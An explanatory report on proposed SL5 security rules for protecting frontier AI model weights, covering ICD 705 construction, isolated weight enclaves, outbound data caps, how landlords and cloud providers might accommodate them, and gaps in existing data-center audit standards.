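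Protected rooms must follow the relevant parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, every entrance must have an entry lock, and windows are banned unless safety codes require them. When secrets are accessible outside locked containers, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes. Racks that process the most sensitive models need metal enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power.

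A government agency normally approves such rooms, but the draft gives the job to the laboratory's own chief security officer or site security manager. The draft lists the value of this self-certification as an open question. At a rented site, that person would approve walls and alarms that another company maintains.

The draft calls the isolated systems that hold protected models Weight Enclaves and requires each to sit in a single facility. A laboratory may have several, but it can't connect them directly by network, and it must move anything too large for the outbound limit on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. They suggest a speculative workaround in which some kinds of training would exchange updates once a day on physical media. For a model offered as widely as Claude, couriers would have to carry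 each new version to every region that runs it.

The draft requires hardware to limit how fast data can leave an enclave, as RAND's stricter levels do. It sets no figure because the right limit depends on the model's size and the attacker.

Copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection, the speed of each internet circuit that Oracle requires for a Dedicated Region, would take about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit a second it would take about 93 days, so the laboratory would have that long to notice before the copy was complete.

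The same limit applies to the model's answers. At about four bytes a token, a 1-megabit connection carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people each receiving 50 tokens a second. That could support a research team but not a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's hidden reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. In her 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart listed as unsolved the question of whether a laboratory could still serve its models to users at all under SL5.

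Thiergart and colleagues write these rules for a single "organization" and don't set separate ones for a landlord or cloud company. The answers in the table are therefore inferences from the services and contracts that such companies already offer.

| Rule | Could a landlord accept it? | Could a neocloud accept it? | Could a hyperscaler accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted pairs and escorts | Probably, if its pumps and power units are outside the protected room. It would resist giving up emergency entry. | Probably. Lambda already lets customers guard a cage and control its doors. | Yes in principle, since AWS uses cleared staff for government regions. A private customer would be vetting the provider's employees. |
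| ICD 705 construction | In a new building, at the tenant's expense. A finished hall would need major work. | Only if its landlord agrees | At new sites. AWS already runs regions for classified work. |
| One facility for each enclave | Yes, it has no reason to object | Yes, for a cluster in one place | With difficulty where training spans several sites, as at Microsoft's Fairwater |
| Cap on outgoing data and no outside network | Yes, if the tenant runs its own network | Only if its staff manage the machines from inside | Only in a region built to run without an outside connection |

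Escorts would be expensive at a large site, where dozens of GPUs can develop faults in a day. Even if only some needed a technician, the laboratory would have to provide escorts around the clock or vet the operator's repair crew to the highest level.

The network rule is the hardest for cloud companies to accept, because remote management is central to their business. The SL5 network can't have outside connections, so a neocloud's engineers couldn't reach the BMCs from their own office. Amazon would have to put a separate control plane inside the site. Oracle's standard terms for a Dedicated Region require unrestricted management traffic, which would break the rule. A hyperscaler could instead offer something like its classified regions, at a higher price and with slower updates.

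The draft would also require the laboratory's suppliers to pass its security requirements on to their subcontractors. This is useful where a neocloud rents its hall from a property company, because the guards would then work under requirements set by the laboratory. The laboratory would still need a way to check that each company had complied.

### What existing audits cover

Most data centers hold certificates under older standards, and Anthropic probably means these when it requires its vendors to hold "recognized certifications." *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examined how well widely used standards such as SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several from NIST fit the training of frontier models.

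Its main finding is that nobody designed these standards for AI training. They remain useful for ordinary data centers, but they leave gaps in places where an operator has the most power:

- An attacker who takes over the management plane, including the BMCs, could spread through a whole cluster.
- Accelerators, network cards and switches add firmware that the buyer has to trust, and there are too few vendors for the buyer to bargain hard.
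- A checkpoint is both a backup for a long training run and a portable copy of the model, and the standards don't sufficiently protect its integrity or limit who can read it.
- Few standards outside classified work ask for enough protection against radio emissions.

A neocloud with a clean SOC 2 report might still have a poorly secured BMC network, because the standard doesn't single out BMCs as especially dangerous.

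The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management plane as the most sensitive network in the building, vetting firmware suppliers and tightening access to checkpoint storage. It also recommends adding AI-specific requirements to an established baseline such as NIST's, as the SL5 draft does.

The analysis compares documents and didn't test any data center, so it can't show how often these gaps lead to theft. It covers only training sites with one owner and one tenant, the simplest case, and acknowledges that other ownership models complicate the problem. At a site like Beacon Point, an auditor would have to work out which of several companies was responsible for each gap.

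### What level the laboratories have reached

Public estimates of laboratories' security are rare. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving firmly toward SL3, that a few very advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were still much lower. She noted that none of this was public and that the estimate was her own.

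Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works with the laboratories' security staff, so she had better information than most outsiders. She was also arguing that the industry should do more, which gave her a reason to emphasize the shortfall. Her estimate is well over a year old, and laboratories have since begun using many new sites.

Rating each laboratory at a single level can also mislead. A laboratory might meet SL3's conditions on unshared machines and independent guards at a dedicated training site, then send the finished model to dozens of ordinary cloud regions that meet neither. Habryka argued similarly about Anthropic that a company's weight security can be no better than that of its computing providers. If every region holds a complete copy, a thief needs to breach only the least protected one.
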